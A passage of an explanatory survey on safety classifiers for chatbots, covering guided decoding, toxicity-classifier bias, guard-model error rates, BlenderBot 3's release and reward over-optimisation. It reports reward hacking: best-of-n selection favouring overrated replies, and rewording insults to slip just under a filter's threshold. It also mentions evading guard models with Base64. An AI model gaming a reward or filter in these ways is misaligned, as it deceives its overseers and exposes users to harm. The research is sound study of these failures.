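where y is a complete response, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a useful one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1, the useful answer's share rises to 23%. At β = 0.2, it rises to 94%.

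This is the same soft veto applied to whole responses, with 1/β in place of γ. Training and guided decoding can therefore have the same goal, though in practice both only approximate it.

The main difference is when the computation happens. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, and each round took one to two days on 256 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The trained model needs no classifier to write a response. Guided decoding avoids this training but adds computation to every response.

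Control during decoding is still useful when developers can't retrain the model, want different settings for different users, or need to respond quickly to a new problem. BlenderBot 3x kept a separate safety classifier for this kind of control. Xu and colleagues retrained the classifier on labelled conversations from the public, which raised its F1 for detecting unsafe messages in those conversations from 51.4 to 98.4 without changing the chatbot. The old score was low partly because the old classifier was running during those conversations, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had missed.

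### Learning from what users do next

Since few people rate replies, developers may want to use behaviour observable in every conversation, such as whether the user keeps talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several such signals on 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. One of them counted a reply as good if the user's next message had at least 20 words. The theory is that people write more when they are enjoying a conversation, but this signal also counts a reply as good when it provokes a long, angry message.

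For each signal, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. They then used the classifier to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot, and the table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A language model was used to label whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

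| Predicted next message from the user | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no prediction | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any message at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
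| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the 12.0 and the 9.5 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people didn't like the results any better. Both provocation and questions can prompt a user to reply. Most of the classifiers made the chatbot ask for information more often. With the "not negative" signal, it did so in 60.0% of its replies, up from 32.5%.

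The classifier that predicted joy gave nearly the best result with the crowdworkers and halved the number of controversial replies. But Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy could also avoid serious conversations, such as those about injustice or a bad day. Someone who has just failed a driving test may need a reply that doesn't produce joy.

Han and colleagues tried a similar idea at a much larger scale, on the Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply they love, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, so the researchers took hearts as a sign of satisfaction. They trained a classifier on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart.

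The classifier worked well for comparing chatbots. Across ten versions that hadn't been trained on its scores, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then used it as a reward in training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. If the starting rate was one in a thousand, a 28% rise would bring it to about 1.3 in a thousand.

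The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and the model trained with the larger weight on hearts picked up some affectionate goodbyes that earned hearts but didn't help users. According to the paper's introduction, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the results show that both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The classifier also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

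## What do toxicity classifiers get wrong?

Toxicity classifiers can pick up misleading patterns from their training data, as Meta's hearts classifier did when it marked down justified refusals. Many insults mention gay or Muslim people, so a classifier trained on insults may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, even in a friendly sentence. It may also miss a cruel remark because it is politely worded.

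A chatbot that relies on a toxicity classifier in training or decoding inherits both kinds of mistake. The classifiers below give higher scores to more toxic text.

### Flagging harmless text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether lower toxicity scores mean less toxic text in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tried three ways of making the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The first was to train the model without web pages that Perspective API scored as toxic. The second was to generate up to four continuations of each prompt and keep the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. The third was PPLM, which shifts the model's activations during generation.

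They then generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often Perspective API flagged at least one.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Training data filtered, strictest version | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtered | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

People also rated 300 continuations from each version and agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But they often disagreed with Perspective API about the continuations it scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were false positives. One likely reason is that the methods had removed much of the truly toxic text, so the classifier's mistakes made up more of the high-scoring text that remained. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the most strictly filtered training data.

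Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about or by minorities. The loss rose more for sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English. But raters saw little difference in the quality of the text the model generated, scoring the detoxified versions within 4% of the original on grammar and within 1% on making sense and staying consistent with the prompt.

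Filtering the output raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, which looks like good news. Welbl and colleagues explain why it may not be. If a filter lets through every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−(1/n) × log ε

If a filter blocks 99% of all texts about women, the chatbot will hardly ever mention women, but the loss on a 100-token text about them rises by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046 per token. A filter can therefore be heavily biased even when the loss rises only slightly.

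In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that detoxifying GPT-2 damaged its output in ways readers could see. They tested four methods: further training on nontoxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four used the same set of labelled online comments as training data.

PPLM made the model's perplexity 2.1 times as high on nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without either PPLM or GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on the same tweets in white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

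Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect, with plain GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the tweet was in African American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's text better at staying on topic half as often for these tweets as for the others. One tweet described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Some of the overall damage probably comes from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch applies to both dialects.

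Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words for those groups appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones.

Guided decoding can magnify a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a 0.95 chance of being acceptable if the next word is "tall" and 0.60 if it is "gay". With a guidance weight of 5, "gay" becomes about ten times less likely relative to "tall". The chatbot will rarely use the word, even though no threshold has blocked it.

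Some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves, so flagging their messages as toxic is a mistake. Vetoing a chatbot's response that contains the same words could still be correct. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own and shouldn't generate these words, though they accept that some applications may be exceptions.

### Has the problem shrunk?

Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The better ones rarely flag harmless text just because it contains alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.88% of the prompts with three such words, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.65%, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.54% and Granite flagged 10.62%. In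 *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), the guard model Arbiter flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Results on everyday text are similar. *PGuard* reports that its versions flagged an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless real-world queries and 2.32% to 2.80% of harmless responses. Both versions of Qwen3Guard flagged a higher percentage of the queries.

A low rate of false positives can also mean that a classifier is lenient. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, written reasoning and final responses. Llama Guard 3 and 4 missed harmful text at a much higher rate than they wrongly flagged safe text. ShieldGemma did the opposite and blocked a lot of safe text, although it had flagged nothing on NotInject. One test of over-refusal is therefore not enough to judge a guard model.

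Classifiers show less sign of progress on text about minorities. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table gives their results on two datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that are often hateful without using slurs. HateXplain contains short posts written by people, many of them openly abusive.

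| Service | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hateful missed | HateXplain, harmless flagged | HateXplain, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

All five services flagged over 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

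Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the identity words themselves were responsible by swapping them for words describing the majority group and changing nothing else in the sentence. The word "gay" added 0.24 to the score on average, enough to move a sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes a hateful remark to object to it.

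Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found the same weaknesses in newer guard models. They used HateCheck, a test suite in which hateful and harmless messages share words. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the counter-speech and 52% of the harmless messages with reclaimed slurs. They report that in the original 2021 HateCheck study, four older classifiers got roughly 60% to 82% of the reclaimed-slur messages wrong. This suggests only a little improvement over five years.

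Developers built these guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, but the researchers tested them on posts about other people. All three researchers also have ties to a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

The bias against dialects also persists. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the texts in African American Language. They often scored the mainstream version higher, and they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn the same bias.

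The most recent dialect figures are for the text classifiers that image generators use to check requests. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared five English dialects with standard American English. One filter's rate of blocking harmless requests was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English. Typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap varied a lot and was close to zero for Indian English. Chatbot guard models may behave differently.

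### Missing harmful text

A toxicity classifier that reads only the chatbot's reply can't detect what the reply is agreeing with. For example, a user might say that immigrants are ruining the country, and the chatbot might reply, "You make a fair point. I've often thought so myself." The reply is polite, and it would be harmless if the user had complained about the buses, so the classifier has to give it the same score in both conversations.

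A classifier that reads the user's message as well as the response has enough information to recognize when the response agrees with a hateful statement, but it still has to learn that such agreement is also hateful. Most toxicity labels apply to single messages, so they provide few examples of this kind of agreement, which may help to explain the gap between human and classifier ratings of DIRECTOR.

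Sometimes even the whole conversation isn't enough to tell whether a message is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. The message is innocent if it comes from an older brother planning a surprise present, but it may be part of an attempt at sexual abuse if it comes from an adult stranger. A text classifier may not have any information about who sent it.

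Hateful statements can also avoid the words that classifiers flag. One ToxiGen example claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no group. In the commercial audit, the five services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often contributed to these errors.

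*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guard models recognised openly hateful text well but stereotypes poorly. On two collections of biased text, Llama Guard 3 had F1 scores of 16.8 and 0, while a classifier based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored 94.7 and 100. Since a classifier can do the task, Llama Guard 3's low scores probably reflect what its developers trained it to detect.

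People can also disguise their words to try to get past a guard model. *TRACE* found that guard models were vulnerable to prompts written in codes such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

### Other languages

Classifiers miss more toxic messages in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on HateCheck in eleven languages. The "harmless" messages in the next table resemble hate speech, and the "hateful" ones contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The Qwen3Guard figures are for an 8-billion-parameter version. PolyGuard is a guard model trained in 17 languages, including all those in the table.

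| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hateful missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

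Of the six languages, Hindi was the one in which both guard models flagged the fewest harmless messages and missed the most hateful ones. If the developers published only false positives, the models would appear to work best in Hindi. PolyGuard had both problems in Arabic, where its false positive rate was the highest of the six and its miss rate was the second highest.

Using a larger version of Qwen3Guard helped much more in English than in Arabic. In English, the version with 8 billion parameters flagged fewer harmless messages than the one with 0.6 billion (26.2% instead of 41.3%) and missed fewer hateful ones (8.6% instead of 15.0%). In Arabic, it also flagged fewer harmless messages, but it missed more hateful ones (63.4% instead of 49.7%). Most of the change in Arabic occurred because the larger version flagged messages less readily.

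These percentages don't describe ordinary conversation, because HateCheck's messages are deliberately difficult and follow a limited number of templates, with only about 20 per language for hate without explicit words. The gaps for Arabic and Hindi are still much larger than the researchers would expect by chance, and native speakers could tell the two kinds of message apart far better than the guard models.

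### Why most flags can be wrong

False positives matter more when toxic messages are rare. In the BlenderBot 3x paper, Xu and colleagues reported how often crowdworkers judged BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate during its public release. The rate was 0.59% in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, where the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. These rates exclude messages that BlenderBot 3's safety layer had already removed.

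Suppose we check 10,000 of the messages from standard conversations with another classifier, and assume it catches 90% of inappropriate messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch about 53 of the 59 inappropriate messages, but also flag about 497 of the 9,941 acceptable ones. Only about one in ten of its 550 flags would be correct.

In adversarial conversations, 240 of the 10,000 messages are inappropriate. The same classifier catches 216 and wrongly flags 488, so about three in ten flags are correct. The general formula is

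share of flags that are correct = (c × b) / [c × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of messages that are inappropriate (the base rate), c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags.

The assumed 5% false-positive rate is somewhat high for current guard models. At 2.5%, close to what *PGuard* reports for harmless responses, about 18% of the flags in standard conversations would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 0.5% of acceptable messages.

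The first filter's flags are more often correct because more of the messages it checks are inappropriate. Suppose the chatbot originally writes 534 inappropriate messages in every 10,000. A classifier with the same assumed accuracy catches 481 of them and wrongly flags 473 acceptable ones, so about half of its flags are correct. It lets through 53 inappropriate messages and 8,993 acceptable ones, so 0.59% of the remaining messages are inappropriate. If a second classifier were equally accurate on those messages, only about one in ten of its flags would be correct. Perspective API's high scores became less reliable in a similar way when Welbl and colleagues detoxified their model.

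A second classifier is more useful for checking the first one's flags. If the two made mistakes independently, rejecting only the messages that both flag would reduce wrong flags in standard conversations from 497 to about 25 and still catch about 48 of the 59 inappropriate messages. About two thirds of the flags would then be correct. Real classifiers often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

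The effect of a wrong flag depends on what the system does next. If the chatbot changes the subject whenever a reply is flagged, a 5% false-positive rate would interrupt about 40% of ten-reply conversations, assuming the errors are independent. If the flag only sends the message to a slower check, the user may never notice.

### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on Friday, 5 August 2022. By Monday, journalists and users had published some embarrassing conversations with it. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reports that the chatbot told one reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be", and said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. A Fortune newsletter, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022), adds that the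 chatbot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber.

BlenderBot 3 made both political remarks while its safety layer was running, but neither contains an obvious insult. The claim about Jewish people repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory in cautious language. The claim about Trump is false rather than toxic, so even a perfect toxicity classifier would have let it through.

Meta had warned that the chatbot might be offensive, and its figures made such remarks look very rare. Shuster and colleagues had announced that users flagged 0.16% of responses as inappropriate. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, updated that figure to 0.11%, based on 260,000 messages. She called the offensive responses painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building better chatbots.

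The public examples don't contradict these figures, since 0.11% of 260,000 messages is about 290. But users' flags greatly underestimate the problem. Over the first three and a half months, users flagged 0.10% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers who later read a sample judged 1.1% inappropriate. Most users never left feedback, and someone who had provoked an offensive reply for fun had little reason to report it. If the crowdworkers' rate also held in the first few days, those 260,000 messages included nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones.

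Rates per message also understate how likely a user is to see an inappropriate message during a conversation. The chatbot averaged about 12 messages in a standard conversation and 13 in an adversarial one. If inappropriate messages occurred at random, about 7% of standard conversations and 28% of adversarial ones would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

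Bloomberg also reported Meta's claim that its methods had reduced offensive responses by 90%. Even if the claim is true, we can't tell how many offensive responses remained without knowing how many there were to begin with.

### Can thresholds, context and better labels fix this?

Developers can reply that many of these errors come from using a classifier badly. They could choose a better threshold, give the classifier more of the conversation, or train it on better labels. Some evidence supports each of these changes.

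AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it shows how much a better one could achieve. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ToxiGen, Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83 but classified only 62% of the texts correctly, because it missed three quarters of the hateful ones, though it flagged almost none of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, with a modest increase in harmless texts flagged.

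A threshold can't separate toxic texts from harmless ones if the classifier ranks them in the wrong order. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the large Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, so no threshold would make it reliable in those two languages. On the same messages, individual native speakers scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92 respectively on a comparable measure.

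A single threshold also does not remove bias between dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on African American English than on standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, where a classifier flags almost everything or almost nothing. Separate thresholds could equalise the rates, but the system would first have to infer each user's dialect, and reducing false positives might also mean missing more abuse.

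More context helps less than one might expect. Even when given the earlier conversation, Dinan and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of only 66.4 on messages that were offensive in context. Information about the speaker might help more with a message like the one to the 13-year-old, but collecting it would mean analysing more of people's private conversations.

Improving the labels has to start with the annotators. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. But more data in the right language isn't always enough. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, much of it machine-translated from English, and its AUC was no higher than Qwen3Guard's in either language.

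The strongest case for better labels is BlenderBot 3x's safety classifier, which became much better at judging BlenderBot 3's conversations with real users after retraining. Xu and colleagues say that its performance on older public datasets was unaffected, which is true for three of the four. On the fourth, the adversarial messages from Build it Break it Fix it, F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7 because the retrained classifier was worse at recognising disguised insults.

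## What happens when responses are optimised to pass the classifier?

A classifier's mistakes do more damage when a system searches for responses that score well. A reranker shows the candidate with the highest score, which may be the best response or one that the classifier overrates. The more candidates the system compares, the more likely it is to find a badly overrated one. Guided decoding and training carry the same risk because they also favour high-scoring text.

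### Why more candidates can make things worse

Suppose a chatbot answers "I failed my driving test again" with a useful reply 20% of the time, and the classifier scores these replies 0.9. Nearly all the other replies are dull and score 0.5. But one reply in a thousand advises the user to give up driving for good, and it scores 0.99 because its wording is sympathetic.

A reranker will show an overrated reply whenever one is among the candidates. It will show a useful reply only if the n candidates include at least one useful reply and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ.

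| Candidates | Shows a useful reply | Shows the overrated reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 1% |
| 25 | 97% | 2% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |

The classifier is the same in every row and misjudges only one reply in a thousand. It is very helpful with 25 candidates, but with 1,000 it usually picks the worst reply.

A system that uses only a threshold, and chooses at random among the responses that pass, reaches a ceiling instead of declining. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this case. Let a be the probability that a response is acceptable and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. The chance of showing an acceptable response after N draws is

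(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

A test with few candidates can make a classifier look almost as good as one that never passes a bad response. In the earlier example, the classifier passes 90% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones, and only 5% of responses are acceptable. With two candidates, the system has an 8.4% chance of returning an acceptable response, compared with 8.8% if the classifier never passed a bad one. With ten candidates, the chances are 25% and 37%. Adding more candidates can never raise the first figure above 32%, while the second would approach 100%.

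### Measuring over-optimisation

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In an early attempt to measure this problem for language models, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how the true quality of responses changes as their reward-model scores rise.

Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then had a proxy pick the best of n responses and checked the gold score of its choice.

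To measure how hard they were optimising, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen responses and the language model's ordinary ones. For the best of n, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

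where zero is the average score without selection. The number α describes how fast selection improves responses at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors count against it later. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 for ten candidates, 1.00 for 100, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 60,000.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but it over-optimised by about the same amount.

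Random error alone can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve around zero, the expected quality of a response with score x is

x × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's score is noise. The winner is therefore not as good as its score, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

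These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and the gold model, which stood in for people, had the same basic design as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that similarities between the reward models may make the results differ from those with human judges. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

### How much selection is too much?

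Later work has found the same rise and fall, although *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-n selection still assume an accurate classifier.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average true quality of the chosen response can change direction at most once as n grows, so a developer who has found a peak doesn't need to search for a second one.

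Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both classifier scores and true scores. It can set either n or λ, the strength of a gentler rule called soft best-of-n. This rule chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so the highest-scoring candidate is the most likely choice but not a certain one. With λ = 5 and one reply of each kind from the driving-test example, the overrated reply would be chosen 58% of the time instead of every time, the useful reply 37% and the dull one 5%.

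The best λ is the value at which a higher classifier score no longer goes with higher quality among the responses the system would choose. If higher scores don't go with higher quality even at λ = 0, the system should ignore the classifier.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. But the true scores have to come from people or from a model that takes too much compute to run on every response. Developers would also have to repeat the calibration if users began to talk about different things.

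The right amount of selection also depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the OpenAI experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach.

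That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so more labels help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is

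σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise this limit. Because KL is roughly log n − 1, the number of candidates worth comparing grows at most about in proportion to the number of labelled comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they reweighted responses by e^(β × score) instead of taking the best one. This is the form that a soft veto on whole responses takes, so a guidance weight can be too high for the amount of labelled data, just as n can.

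### Penalising unusual responses

If the worst errors occur on responses unlike the training data, a system could lower the scores of unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal calculations on typical responses. The network does this well for familiar text and badly for strange text, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness:

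adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

Tests of the method used reasoning problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each problem. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates, followed by the percentage at 512.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
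|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, simple maths | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The reward model gave high scores to long answers with many steps, whether or not they were right. In one case, it ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, but the penalty also reduced the decline on the other two tests. The penalty worked better there without the reward model than with it, though, which is a sign of how poor the reward model was on those tests.

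Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they didn't test it. It may not work, because "typical" here means typical of the language model's own responses. If a chatbot usually agrees with hateful remarks, the method would penalise the rare reply that disagrees.

The same paper describes a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that keeps the distribution of chosen responses close to the original. Generating more candidates then does no harm, but the method rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones.

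Another remedy is to label some of the new high-scoring responses and retrain the reward model on them. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, provided α and β stay the same across rounds. Regular retraining also helps counter determined users, who can get past a fixed classifier.

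### Can a second classifier check the first?

Researchers often evaluate a guided chatbot with a separate classifier that played no part in the guidance. This second classifier can catch mistakes that arose by chance in the guiding classifier's training, because chance will have affected its own training differently, but it may miss mistakes that come from labels both classifiers were trained on.

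For example, suppose 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 responses are unsafe, and a filter catches 80% of those. If it blocks no safe responses, 760 responses get through, of which 60, or 7.9%, are unsafe. An evaluation classifier that also catches 80% of unsafe responses in the original 1,000 then checks the 760. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, it flags 48 of the 60, and the measured unsafe rate is 6.3%. But if it was trained on the same data and misses 50 of the 60, the measured rate is only 1.3%. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 responses could be identical in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

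DIRECTOR's results fit this pattern, since Arora and colleagues trained the guiding and evaluation classifiers on the same labelled messages. DIRECTOR reduced the share of unsafe responses by 75% according to the evaluation classifier and by 55% according to human judges. The reduction the judges found was larger in percentage points, however, because they had rated more of the original chatbot's responses unsafe. The evaluation classifier flagged about 61% as many responses as the judges did for the original chatbot, but only about 34% as many for DIRECTOR. We would expect such a drop if most of the remaining unsafe responses were of a kind that neither classifier recognised.

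Evaluation is a stronger check when the evaluation classifier is trained on different data from the guiding classifier. For example, Meade and colleagues measured a much smaller gain from DIRECTOR when they evaluated it with a classifier trained on indirect hate speech. Human judges remain the best check, especially on responses that the guiding classifier scored as safe.

### Boundary Guidance

Many developers train a language model so that a filter blocks fewer of its responses. Ball and Haupt argue that this training can make the filter less reliable. Their filter, Llama Guard 2, gives each response a score t for how likely it is to be unsafe, so a high score is now bad. It blocks any response that scores above the threshold τ = 0.5.

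If a filter blocks responses that score 0.5 or higher, and training rewards the model only for passing the filter, then rewording an insult to lower its score from 0.9 to 0.49 gets the same reward as writing something kind that scores 0.01. The rewording may take only a small change. Over time, responses collect just below the threshold, where a slight error in the score can let through a harmful response or block a harmless one.

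Ball and Haupt's theorem describes when the threshold is the worst place for a response to be. Let U_show(t) be the average value of showing a response with score t, and U_block(t) the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that

- U_show never rises as t rises;
- U_block never falls as t rises;
- the two are equal at τ, which makes τ the best threshold.

The value of the whole system is then U(t) = max{U_show(t), U_block(t)}, which is lowest at τ and never falls as t moves away from τ. Below τ, showing a response is worth at least as much as at τ and blocking it is worth no more, so showing it is the better choice and the system's value does not fall as t decreases. Above τ, the same argument applies to blocking.

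However, the system's value can stay flat without rising. Suppose showing a safe response is worth 1, showing an unsafe one −1 and blocking anything 0. If the scores are accurate, the expected value of showing a response with score t is U_show(t) = 1 − 2t. The system's value is then 0.8 at a score of 0.1 and zero at every score from 0.5 up, so making an unsafe response more plainly unsafe gains nothing in this case.

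Their training method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold on both sides:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

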